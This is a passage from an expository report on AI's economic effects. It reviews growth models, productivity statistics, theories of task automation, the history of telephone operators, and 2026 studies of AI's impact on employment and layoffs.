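long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. In the slower simulation Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, so growth would eventually reach 19% a year, although the approach is extremely slow. At a Φ of 0.90 it would reach 9%. In the faster simulation Φ is about 2, and growth explodes. Since Φ depends on the chatbot's rate of automation, the distant future in this model is almost pure guesswork. By the authors' own shortcut for estimating it, halving that rate would bring Φ down to about 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3%.

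Projections for the near future are less sensitive, but they have also changed. In the January draft, output was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the May slides, growth on the faster path reached 13% a year by 2040, compared with nearly 10% in March. The slower path rose only slightly.

### Forecasts of much faster growth

Many people in the AI industry expect near-term growth far above either path. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list some of their forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has mentioned 10% to 15% a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas suggests that people prepare for economies that double in the 2030s. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between such forecasts and those of economists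 to the importance economists give to weak links.

Bayesian Investor accepts the mathematics but disagrees about how long people will remain the weak links. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will resist automation for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. He expects machines to do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. Once machines do all the essential work, growth is limited by things like energy, and σ between human and machine tasks no longer matters.

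The argument is strong if the robots arrive. His main evidence is that AI has improved quickly at software tasks, and he expects the same for physical ones. The robot tests of 2026 support him on speed, since language models improved greatly within months, but the best one still failed nine in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots. Four more years of such progress could be enough, though nobody has shown that the trend will hold outside laboratories.

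Another group of critics thinks research will speed up first. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which research in one field helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

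Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so research can't become fully automated while ordinary work lags behind. Davidson and colleagues allow software research to be fully automated first, which is more realistic given how much code AI already writes. But it matters whether full automation of software research is close, and in Epoch AI's test, leading models fell far short of a training method that people had invented.

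Moll and Imas take a position in between. They expect AI's abilities to grow explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. That is still at least double the American average of about 2% a year over the past 150 years. They add that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

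Charles Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and growth. Anthropic is one of the companies whose staff make the higher forecasts. The March draft predates his employment there, and its slower path is well below Amodei's forecast.

### What productivity data show

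Economists' forecasts in 2024 were much smaller. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's rate would make the economy about 1% larger, and Aghion and Bunel's would make it about 7% larger. Both forecasts came before AI agents could finish a day's programming by themselves, so they are more useful as a record of how economists saw the early chatbots than as forecasts of what AI will do now.

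American productivity growth has risen by about as much as in the higher forecast, but the rise began before either forecast appeared. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the data in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026). Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, after large swings during the pandemic that he thinks were mostly a measurement problem. If the faster rate lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. During the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, productivity grew by nearly 3% a year.

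The match with Aghion and Bunel's forecast was probably a coincidence, at least at first. Productivity growth sped up before companies had invested much in AI, when Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the speedup lasts.

Syverson also checked whether the industries that use AI most had sped up most, by comparing each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Industries where more firms had adopted AI tended to improve more, but the pattern was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because it improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail the relationship was more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns that leaving out an industry because it doesn't fit is poor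 statistics. The later period also begins before the first popular chatbots, so they can't have caused some of the change.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. In that series, output per hour rose by only 0.2% over a year, while the ordinary figure for the last quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 1.8%. One year is a short period for such a measure, so this is weak evidence that Syverson's four-year trend isn't real, but it does suggest that some of the recent growth came from the business cycle.

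Neither reading fits Jones and Tonetti's faster path, on which growth would already have exceeded 4% a year when the simulation began in 2020. They present that path as an extreme case, not a forecast, and machines could still start improving at that rate later. The slower path is much harder to test because it adds only half a percentage point to growth over half a century, which ordinary swings in the data would easily hide.

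Productivity statistics could also be missing some of AI's effect. If a company pays staff to build an office, statisticians count the office as output. If it pays the same staff to redesign its work around AI, they usually count the wages but not the result, so productivity looks lower than it is. Years later the new way of working produces more, and because nobody recorded it as an investment, productivity looks higher than it is. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call this the productivity J-curve. For earlier technologies, they found that the first phase could last well over a decade and that the total error could exceed 10%. Slow growth in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that AI adds little, though we would also see slow growth if AI did add little.

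## What happens to workers when part of a job is automated

Automation can change who works and what they earn even when it adds almost nothing to national output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm that moves a task from a worker to an equally expensive machine makes the same goods at the same cost, but the worker loses the task. Whether she also loses her job or some of her pay depends on how much more customers buy, which tasks the firm still needs her to do, and whether anyone finds new work for her.

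### Lost tasks, lower prices and new work

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo describe one effect that lowers the demand for workers and two that raise it. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect comes from lower costs. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and workers are needed for the parts of the extra work that machines can't do. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines.

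The productivity effect depends on customers. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, and the price halves too. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), measures how strongly sales respond to the price. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, and each unit needs half as much labour, so:

employment afterwards / employment before = ½ × 2^ε

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 41% and employment falls to 71% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales almost triple and employment rises to 141%.

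Prices usually fall by a smaller percentage than the labour needed to make the product. If wages are half of the product's cost, halving the labour cuts the total cost by only a quarter, even if the machine is free.

| Price elasticity of demand | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 77% |
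| 2.4 | 264% | 100% |

In the last column, customers have to respond very strongly for the industry to employ as many people as it did before. Elasticity can also change over time. People who owned one pair of shoes probably bought more when shoes became cheap, but people with ten pairs may not buy an eleventh.

The same arithmetic applies to a suggestion Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in May 2026, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Each lawyer, for example, could then serve ten times as many clients, so demand for legal work would have to grow tenfold to keep all the lawyers busy. If legal fees fell to a tenth and the elasticity of demand was 0.5, about a third of the lawyers would still have work. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that better service can also bring in clients who never used a lawyer before, which would leave more lawyers with work.

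When a product gets cheaper and people don't buy more of it, they have money left for other things, so jobs can disappear in one industry and appear in another. But the new jobs may be in another town or need skills the displaced workers don't have.

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, displacement of American workers sped up in the three decades before their study, especially in manufacturing, while productivity grew more slowly and fewer new tasks appeared. They inferred the changes in tasks from industry statistics instead of counting tasks, so other changes in how an industry divides its income between workers and owners could be mistaken for displacement. Public spending may affect how much new work appears. Autor and colleagues found that building war plants in the 1940s seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid work that needed more expertise.

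### Losing the easy part or the hard part

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of work that followed fixed rules, such as recording transactions, compiling inventories and calculating prices. Computers took over much of it in both jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, report what happened next, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
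| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their typical hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their typical hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Their explanation is that computers took over the easy part of accounting clerks' work and the hard part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the reconciling and problem-solving that need training. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping and price calculations, and kept counting and stocking. Far more people could do the remaining inventory work, so employers could hire more inventory clerks at lower wages.

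The argument assumes that a person can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it. It also assumes that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks. For example, professionals who travel for work file their own expense claims, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Without the second assumption, a firm could give the easy tasks to one person and the hard ones to another, and automating one person's tasks would not change the other's job.

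Whether a task is easy or hard depends on the job. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. A language model that writes simple code may therefore help a senior engineer but hurt a junior one.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 American occupations, using a measure of expertise that didn't depend on pay. They counted a task as expert if its official description contained rare words that mostly appear in a single field. They then compared the task lists of 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much occupations differ), wages rose by 18% and employment fell. Separately, employment rose in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them.

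This helps to explain why pay in jobs full of routine tasks has sometimes risen while employment fell. But the accounting clerks' figures have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may have needed fewer clerks once software had made each one more productive. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for an occupation's work has an elasticity above 1. Some of the 39% rise in pay may also have come from the least skilled clerks losing their jobs, which would have increased average pay even if nobody got a raise.

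The theory is also more convincing for inventory clerks, who lost their hardest tasks, than for accounting clerks, who lost easy ones. If a worker must be able to do every task in a job, removing the hardest one clearly lets more people qualify. Removing an easy task leaves the hardest one in place, so fewer people qualify only if skill at the hard part now matters more. That is plausible for a clerk who was slow at reconciling accounts but used to spend most of the day filing.

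Automation can make a job simpler at one point and more technical at another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the planning and left people with simple physical work. Robots may now take over much of that physical work, which would leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

### Exposure across the whole job or in a few tasks

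Two jobs with the same average exposure to AI can have very different prospects. Suppose a job consists of two tasks that take four hours each, and each new tool halves the time one task needs. If each task gets one tool, four hours of work remain. If both tools are for the same task, that task falls to one hour and five hours remain. Further tools for the same task soon save little labour, and the worker can spend the freed time on the other task.

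Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, looked for this pattern in firms' employment from 2010 to 2023. They searched online résumés for the employees who built each firm's AI systems, used a language model to extract what the systems did, and compared those uses with the tasks of every occupation in the firm. This method misses AI that firms bought from outside.

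Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so Hampole and colleagues used firms' past hiring from universities to separate the effect of AI from that growth. A firm that has long hired from a university finds AI staff more easily if that university starts to produce more of them, whatever the firm's own prospects. The researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the average AI exposure of an occupation's tasks cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%.

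The net effect was small. Within the same firm, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster and already employed more people in those occupations, so the highly paid occupations gained slightly across the economy. Business, financial and engineering jobs lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years, though a falling share does not necessarily mean that anyone lost a job. Even food preparation lost some of its share, because restaurants adopted little AI and grew more slowly.

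The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI that makes predictions. Payroll records since then are a better guide to language models. But the basic pattern seems much older. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents since the mid-nineteenth century with the tasks of each occupation in the US census. Occupations with high average exposure to new inventions generally grew more slowly in the following years. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better. The exception was 1880 to 1920, when the census changed many of its definitions. The task descriptions are the weakest part of the study, because a language model wrote them for every decade from 1850 to 2010.

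The effect also depended on the kind of task. Inventions related to manual tasks were followed by job losses throughout the period. Inventions related to mental tasks were associated with job growth until the 1960s and job losses after that, as computers spread. For tasks that involve dealing with other people, Schmidt and colleagues found no consistent effect. They also found that older workers already in an occupation suffered most from high exposure, while the gains from concentrated exposure were especially large for young workers.

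One forecast is that, in the coming years, AI will favour occupations with less education, lower pay and more men, the opposite of what technology did in the twentieth century. This assumes that AI will mainly take over mental tasks that don't require much experience. The progress of AI agents on long software tasks makes the outlook for educated workers worse, if anything. Faster progress in robotics would weaken the forecast that less educated workers will benefit.

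### Where the freed time goes

Automating some of a worker's tasks leaves her more time for each of the rest. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the idea to automation in 2026. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and the quality of each task depends on how much time she spends on it.

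Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A job has four tasks, and the result is good only if all four are right. A person who spends *h* hours on a task gets it wrong with a probability of 40% divided by *h*. In an eight-hour day she has two hours for each, so each is right 80% of the time, and the whole result is right 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a machine takes over one task, she has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the others and makes fewer mistakes. The last two columns compare a machine that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time:

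| Tasks the machine does | Result is right, 80% machine | Result is right, 95% machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| One | 49% | 58% |
| Two | 52% | 73% |
| Three | 49% | 81% |
| All four | 41% | 81% |

The 80% machine is no better at any task than the hurried person, but giving it two tasks still raises the success rate by a quarter. Gans calls this the focus mechanism. Someone looking at the whole occupation would think the machine was helping workers, although it began by taking one of their tasks. A firm would lose by automating the last two tasks, so it would keep the worker.

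With the 95% machine, she adds nothing, because even if she spends the whole day on one task, she does it no better than the machine. So better automation can first make a worker more valuable and then, once the machine can match her on the final task, make her unnecessary. Gans similarly argues that before full automation, a worker may contribute more than ever, but her bargaining position on pay weakens if the firm can credibly threaten to do without her.

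The mechanism works only if extra attention improves the result and customers will pay for the improvement. A lawyer with more time for strategy may win more cases, but a clerk with twice as long to enter an address won't enter it much better. The machine must also free up time, which it may not do if workers have to check its output, as with the radiologists who have to dismiss false alarms. Gans offers examples but no measurements. He warns that wage records may not show the effect, because people can work longer or harder on the remaining tasks without a change in pay.

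### When a firm can split the job

All of these arguments assume that the worker keeps the rest of the job. A firm that automates half the work of ten employees could instead have five of them do the other half. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, discusses when this is hard to do. Chicago Booth Review, which quotes the book, gives radiology as an example. If one person finds an abnormality and another checks it against the patient's history and decides how urgent it is, the second has to learn what the first already knows.

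A firm can also combine the remaining tasks in new ways. Gans describes a hospital where AI reads the images, which could have the same doctors advise colleagues and check the AI system's performance, or hire a specialist for each task. The choice affects who benefits, because a skill that hardly mattered in the old job may become the main one in the new job. A study that assumes every occupation keeps its old tasks would miss the gains or losses of people who move to redesigned jobs.

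### What happened to telephone operators

The best test of these ideas is the replacement of telephone operators, because one kind of machine took over one well-defined task in hundreds of cities, and each city changed at a known time. AT&T took decades to automate its network, but each local changeover took only minutes. In 1920, operators made up about 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs. Turnover was up to 40% a year, so perhaps one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

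Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to work out when each city changed to dial telephones. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. The date was partly a matter of chance. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. For each city, Feigenbaum and Gross compared how young women's employment changed after dialling arrived with how it changed over the same years in cities of similar size that still had operators. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, so a sudden difference was probably caused by the switch to dialling.

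The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once. Later groups of young women were as likely to have a job as before, however:

| Effect of changing to dial telephones | Women aged 16 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Share of all these women who were operators | −0.66 percentage points |
| Share of all these women who had any job | +0.03 points |
| Operators, as a share of those with jobs | −1.5 points |
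| Restaurant workers, as a share of those with jobs | +0.8 points |
| Typists and secretaries, as a share of those with jobs | +0.5 points |

The estimate for having any job has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so it can't quite rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. But Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in employment among older women or in larger cities. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard, while teenagers were more likely to end up in restaurants. On average, the youngest group worked in occupations that paid about 2% less than they otherwise would have.

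Lower prices can't explain the recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling. Dialling probably saved less than an hour and a half of someone's time a year for the average business telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the young women who were now looking for work. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have long wanted someone to take notes but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. This idea of new work is broader than inventing a task, because stenographers already existed and were new only to these industries.

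Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them to the next census, using family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy website to trace those who had married and changed their names. They compared more than 27,000 operators with working women of the same age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had changed over were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere, a drop of about a third. Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Those who did have jobs were about ten points more likely than comparable women to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

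The machines took over simple local calls and left operators with long-distance, information and emergency calls, which needed more experience. As Autor and Thompson's theory would predict, entry became harder. Young, white, American-born women fell from 59% of telephone company operators in 1930 to 28% in 1940, although a halt in hiring would also have left the company with older staff. The industry still had about 153,000 operators in 1940, up from 135,000 in 1920, even though 60% of AT&T's telephones now had dials, because the network had grown so much. Another 41,000 worked on the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and other businesses, up from 6,000.

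The comparison with English bootmakers suggests that the speed of displacement matters. Bootmaking shrank over decades as fewer young men entered the craft, whereas a telephone operator could lose her job overnight. Economic conditions also mattered. Employment fell after the change to dialling where the Great Depression was most severe, and cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also did worse.

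### When machines can do the other tasks too

The young women who would have become operators went into typing and restaurant work, which the machine that connected calls could not do. A general system might do several of the alternative jobs at once. If companies used the same language model for customer service, bookkeeping and secretarial work within a few years, someone who lost one of these jobs would find fewer openings in the others too. The telephone result is weak evidence about that case, since operators were about 2% of all working women and most other jobs were unaffected.

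New tasks may also protect workers less than they used to. An automatic telephone exchange or a stitching machine could not take on a new task, so people did it until an engineer built another machine. A company can try a general model on a new task the same day. Suppose people do 1,000 kinds of task, machines take over 20 of them each year, and 20 new ones appear. The number people do stays the same. But if machines can do 15 of each year's 20 new ones from the start, people will do only 700 after 20 years. They might all still have jobs, since spending tends to shift towards work that machines can't do, but they would be competing for fewer kinds of work.

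Autor and Thompson reject the idea that there is only so much expertise for people to acquire, and expect valuable new kinds to appear. They worry that these may appear too slowly or in places that displaced workers can't reach. They note that after the Industrial Revolution began, working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising. The people who gain from new work are also rarely those who lost the old work, as the operators found.

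Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which machines do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and human expertise loses its economic value. Under the adoption rule, if a machine can do all of a worker's tasks for $20,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same output. If the machine's cost falls by a fifth each year, that limit drops to about $10,000 after three years. Wages might then be too low to live on, even though some people still had work. Autor and Thompson think the main difficulty would be sharing income and keeping democracies stable once most adults could no longer earn much by working.

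## How fast AI is displacing work

AI could displace people overnight, as dial telephones did, or over decades, as in English bootmaking. Different views of where automation's value comes from imply different speeds.

### The path each view predicts

If firms automate the most profitable tasks first, displacement should be gradual and uneven. Occupations with a lot of work that AI can do cheaply would shrink early, while most others would barely change. Firms would rarely need layoffs, because they could cut staff by not replacing some of the people who leave. Some of the affected occupations might grow, if automating part of the work makes people better at the rest and customers buy more of their work.

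If the large gains come from redesigning whole workflows, few jobs should disappear for years, because firms would need their existing staff to run the business while they paid for new software and procedures. Once the new workflow was ready, a firm could cut many jobs within months. National employment might still fall gradually, because firms would finish at different times, as AT&T's local exchanges did. A sudden national drop would require many firms to finish together, for example because one new AI model made the same redesign practical for all of them.

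If general systems can fill whole roles, displacement should be broad and fast once they are good enough. Employers could give one model the work of bookkeepers, customer service staff and junior programmers within a few years, without much reorganising. Until then there might be little displacement, because when a system does 90% of a job, someone still has to do the rest. Low job losses in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against large losses later, whether from redesigned work or from general systems.

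### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for one in six US workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow employment through June 2026. It compares people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, measuring exposure mainly with the scores that Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023.

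They found no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

A 19% shortfall is measured relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. The shortfall would be 19% if employment rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed jobs, or if it rose from 100 to 123 in less exposed jobs and stayed at 100 in exposed ones. The actual shortfall seems to reflect both a fall in exposed employment and growth elsewhere. In the previous version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations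 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while older workers' employment in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

Most of the adjustment came through reduced hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, and a quarter of them leave or are promoted each year. It used to hire 25 people a year to replace them and now hires 17. After three years it has about 81 juniors and has not laid anyone off.

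Such a change would hardly affect national figures. If one worker in 13 is aged 22 to 25, and a third of those are in highly exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall in that group is about 0.5% of all employment. Some of the people who missed out would have found other work, so the effect on total employment would be smaller still.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the August revision, also distinguishes knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures from knowledge gained through practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge,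 while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice. This fits the idea that language models, which learn from text, can most easily replace people whose main qualification is also having learned from text.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They list several reasons for caution:

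- The gap shrinks when they account for education. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so anything that made life harder for recent graduates in general would look like an effect of AI.
- Some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI. The 2025 version had reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years, so this is a retreat.
- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.
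- When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates still point the same way but depend more on the choice of statistical method than they used to.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. According to the 2025 version, the pattern became most visible in late 2022 and early 2023. In 2023, AI systems could solve only 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a standard test of software engineering, and few employers had reorganised anything around them. Employers might have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, but rising interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom are simpler explanations for such an early change.

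Those explanations work less well for what happened afterwards. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than the end of a temporary boom. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations. A mixture of causes seems most likely, with AI accounting for more of the change in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023.

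*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares exposed jobs with other jobs for young workers, does the same for older workers, and takes the difference. In the main national household survey, young workers came out about an eighth worse, but the number of them in exposed jobs had hardly changed, which makes the gap look less alarming. The present pattern is also unusual, because exposed employment has held steady for older workers, whereas it fell for both young and older workers in the earlier episodes that the paper uses for comparison.

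### Firms in Denmark

Payroll records show which jobs changed, but usually not which firms used AI. Denmark has data on both, because its official survey of firms' technology has asked about AI since 2022 and a national register records every wage payment each month. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) links the two sources, selects firms that first used AI in 2023, and compares each firm's employment with the path it was already on.

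After two years, employment at firms that adopted AI had fallen 6% further below its previous trend than employment at other firms, and by late 2025 it had fallen 11% further. The adopting firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others, and wages did not change.

All of this came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The fixed-cost argument implies the reverse, but fixed costs matter little to firms that rent a general model, and small firms have fewer procedures to change. The Danish result therefore suggests that the slow work of reorganising now holds large organisations back more than the cost of tools does.

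The gap's steady growth fits the gradual path better than a sudden one, though 2023 was early for any firm to have finished a redesign. Firms that adopted AI so soon may also have planned to hire less for other reasons. The adopting firms that shrank employed too few people to change total national employment. Exposed industries lost jobs, but adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that loss.

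### Graduates with worse jobs

Two American studies of new graduates, both from September 2026, seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were five percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their earnings fell by 13%. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in June, July or August 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

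Both could be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, and losses in a few subjects could disappear in the average. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The youngest women in cities that changed to dial telephones had a similar experience. An unemployment rate would miss almost all of this kind of displacement.

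### The Yale analysis and the November reports

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports on an economy-wide analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre. The analysis, dated October 14, 2026, found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow the arrival of AI either.

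This is strong evidence against large displacement so far, but it is compatible with the payroll study. If an occupation employs 1,000 people, 100 of them under 26, and firms hire 19 fewer young people and 19 more experienced ones, its size stays the same. Even without the extra experienced hires, it shrinks by only 1.9%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment.

Three weeks later, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report on two new pieces of evidence. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, found that annual productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) rose from a trend of 2.2% to 5.0% after 2022. A Goldman Sachs chart linked AI exposure to higher unemployment in industries outside technology, such as finance and telecommunications.

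The *Financial Times* warned that Basmajian's figures may reflect smaller workforces more than greater output. If an industry's output grows by 2% a year, output per worker grows by 2% with a constant workforce, but by about 5% if the workforce shrinks by 3%. So productivity growth in these industries could have more than doubled without output growing any faster. Payrolls did shrink in some of them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). If AI caused this, it would have displaced workers while adding little output. But these industries hired heavily during the pandemic, so some would probably have shrunk anyway.

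Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the bank's economists find a statistically significant link between higher AI use and both weaker hiring outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. They see the damage mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. As of June, they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, or about 130,000 a year, which is modest in a country with roughly 160 million workers.

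AI is also creating work that partly hides these losses. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole. This work mostly needs different skills from the jobs that are shrinking, and it ends when the buildings are complete. If spending on data centres falls, national employment could drop sharply even if the number of tasks AI does stays the same.

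*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) suggests that the price of AI is not what limits displacement. It found that the firms most affected by AI replaced each dollar of labour spending with about three cents of AI spending. These are presumably the easiest cases, and the paper does not conclude that total demand for labour will fall. But if firms could usually replace workers this cheaply, they would have replaced far more of them. The limit is more likely that AI still cannot do most of the work well enough, or that firms have not worked out how to use it.

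### Layoffs and surveys

Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. The count omits hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled.

The number of job cuts that companies blame on AI is a poor guide to what AI is doing. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, companies blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, a record. In October the number was 1,265, the lowest of the year. AI systems did not become worse at office work over those five months, so the fall must reflect what firms chose to announce and the reasons they gave. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a critical review by an advocacy group, argues that some companies were correcting excessive hiring or trying to impress investors, and blamed AI for the cuts.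 Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that whether or not AI replaces the individual jobs, the money for them is going to AI. A worker can therefore lose her job because of AI even if AI does none of her tasks.

Workers report many more job losses to AI than companies announce. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans that he commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement.

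If 3% is right, nearly 5 million workers have lost a job to AI, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Goldman's count must miss some losses, because most employers never announce their layoffs, let alone the reasons for them. But Dixon notes that workers often cannot know whether AI was responsible. The sample also included nobody who was out of work at the time, which would make the 3% figure too low. A survey like this misses reduced hiring, the main form of displacement in the payroll study, because people who were never hired cannot say which job they would have had.

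Surveys that also ask about acquaintances produce higher figures. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. A low rate of job loss could produce this result. If 3% of people have lost a job to AI and each respondent thinks of ten others, the chance that at least one of those 11 people has lost a job is 1 − 0.97¹¹, or about 28%. If the true rate is 1%, each respondent would need to think of about 30 others to produce a similar result.

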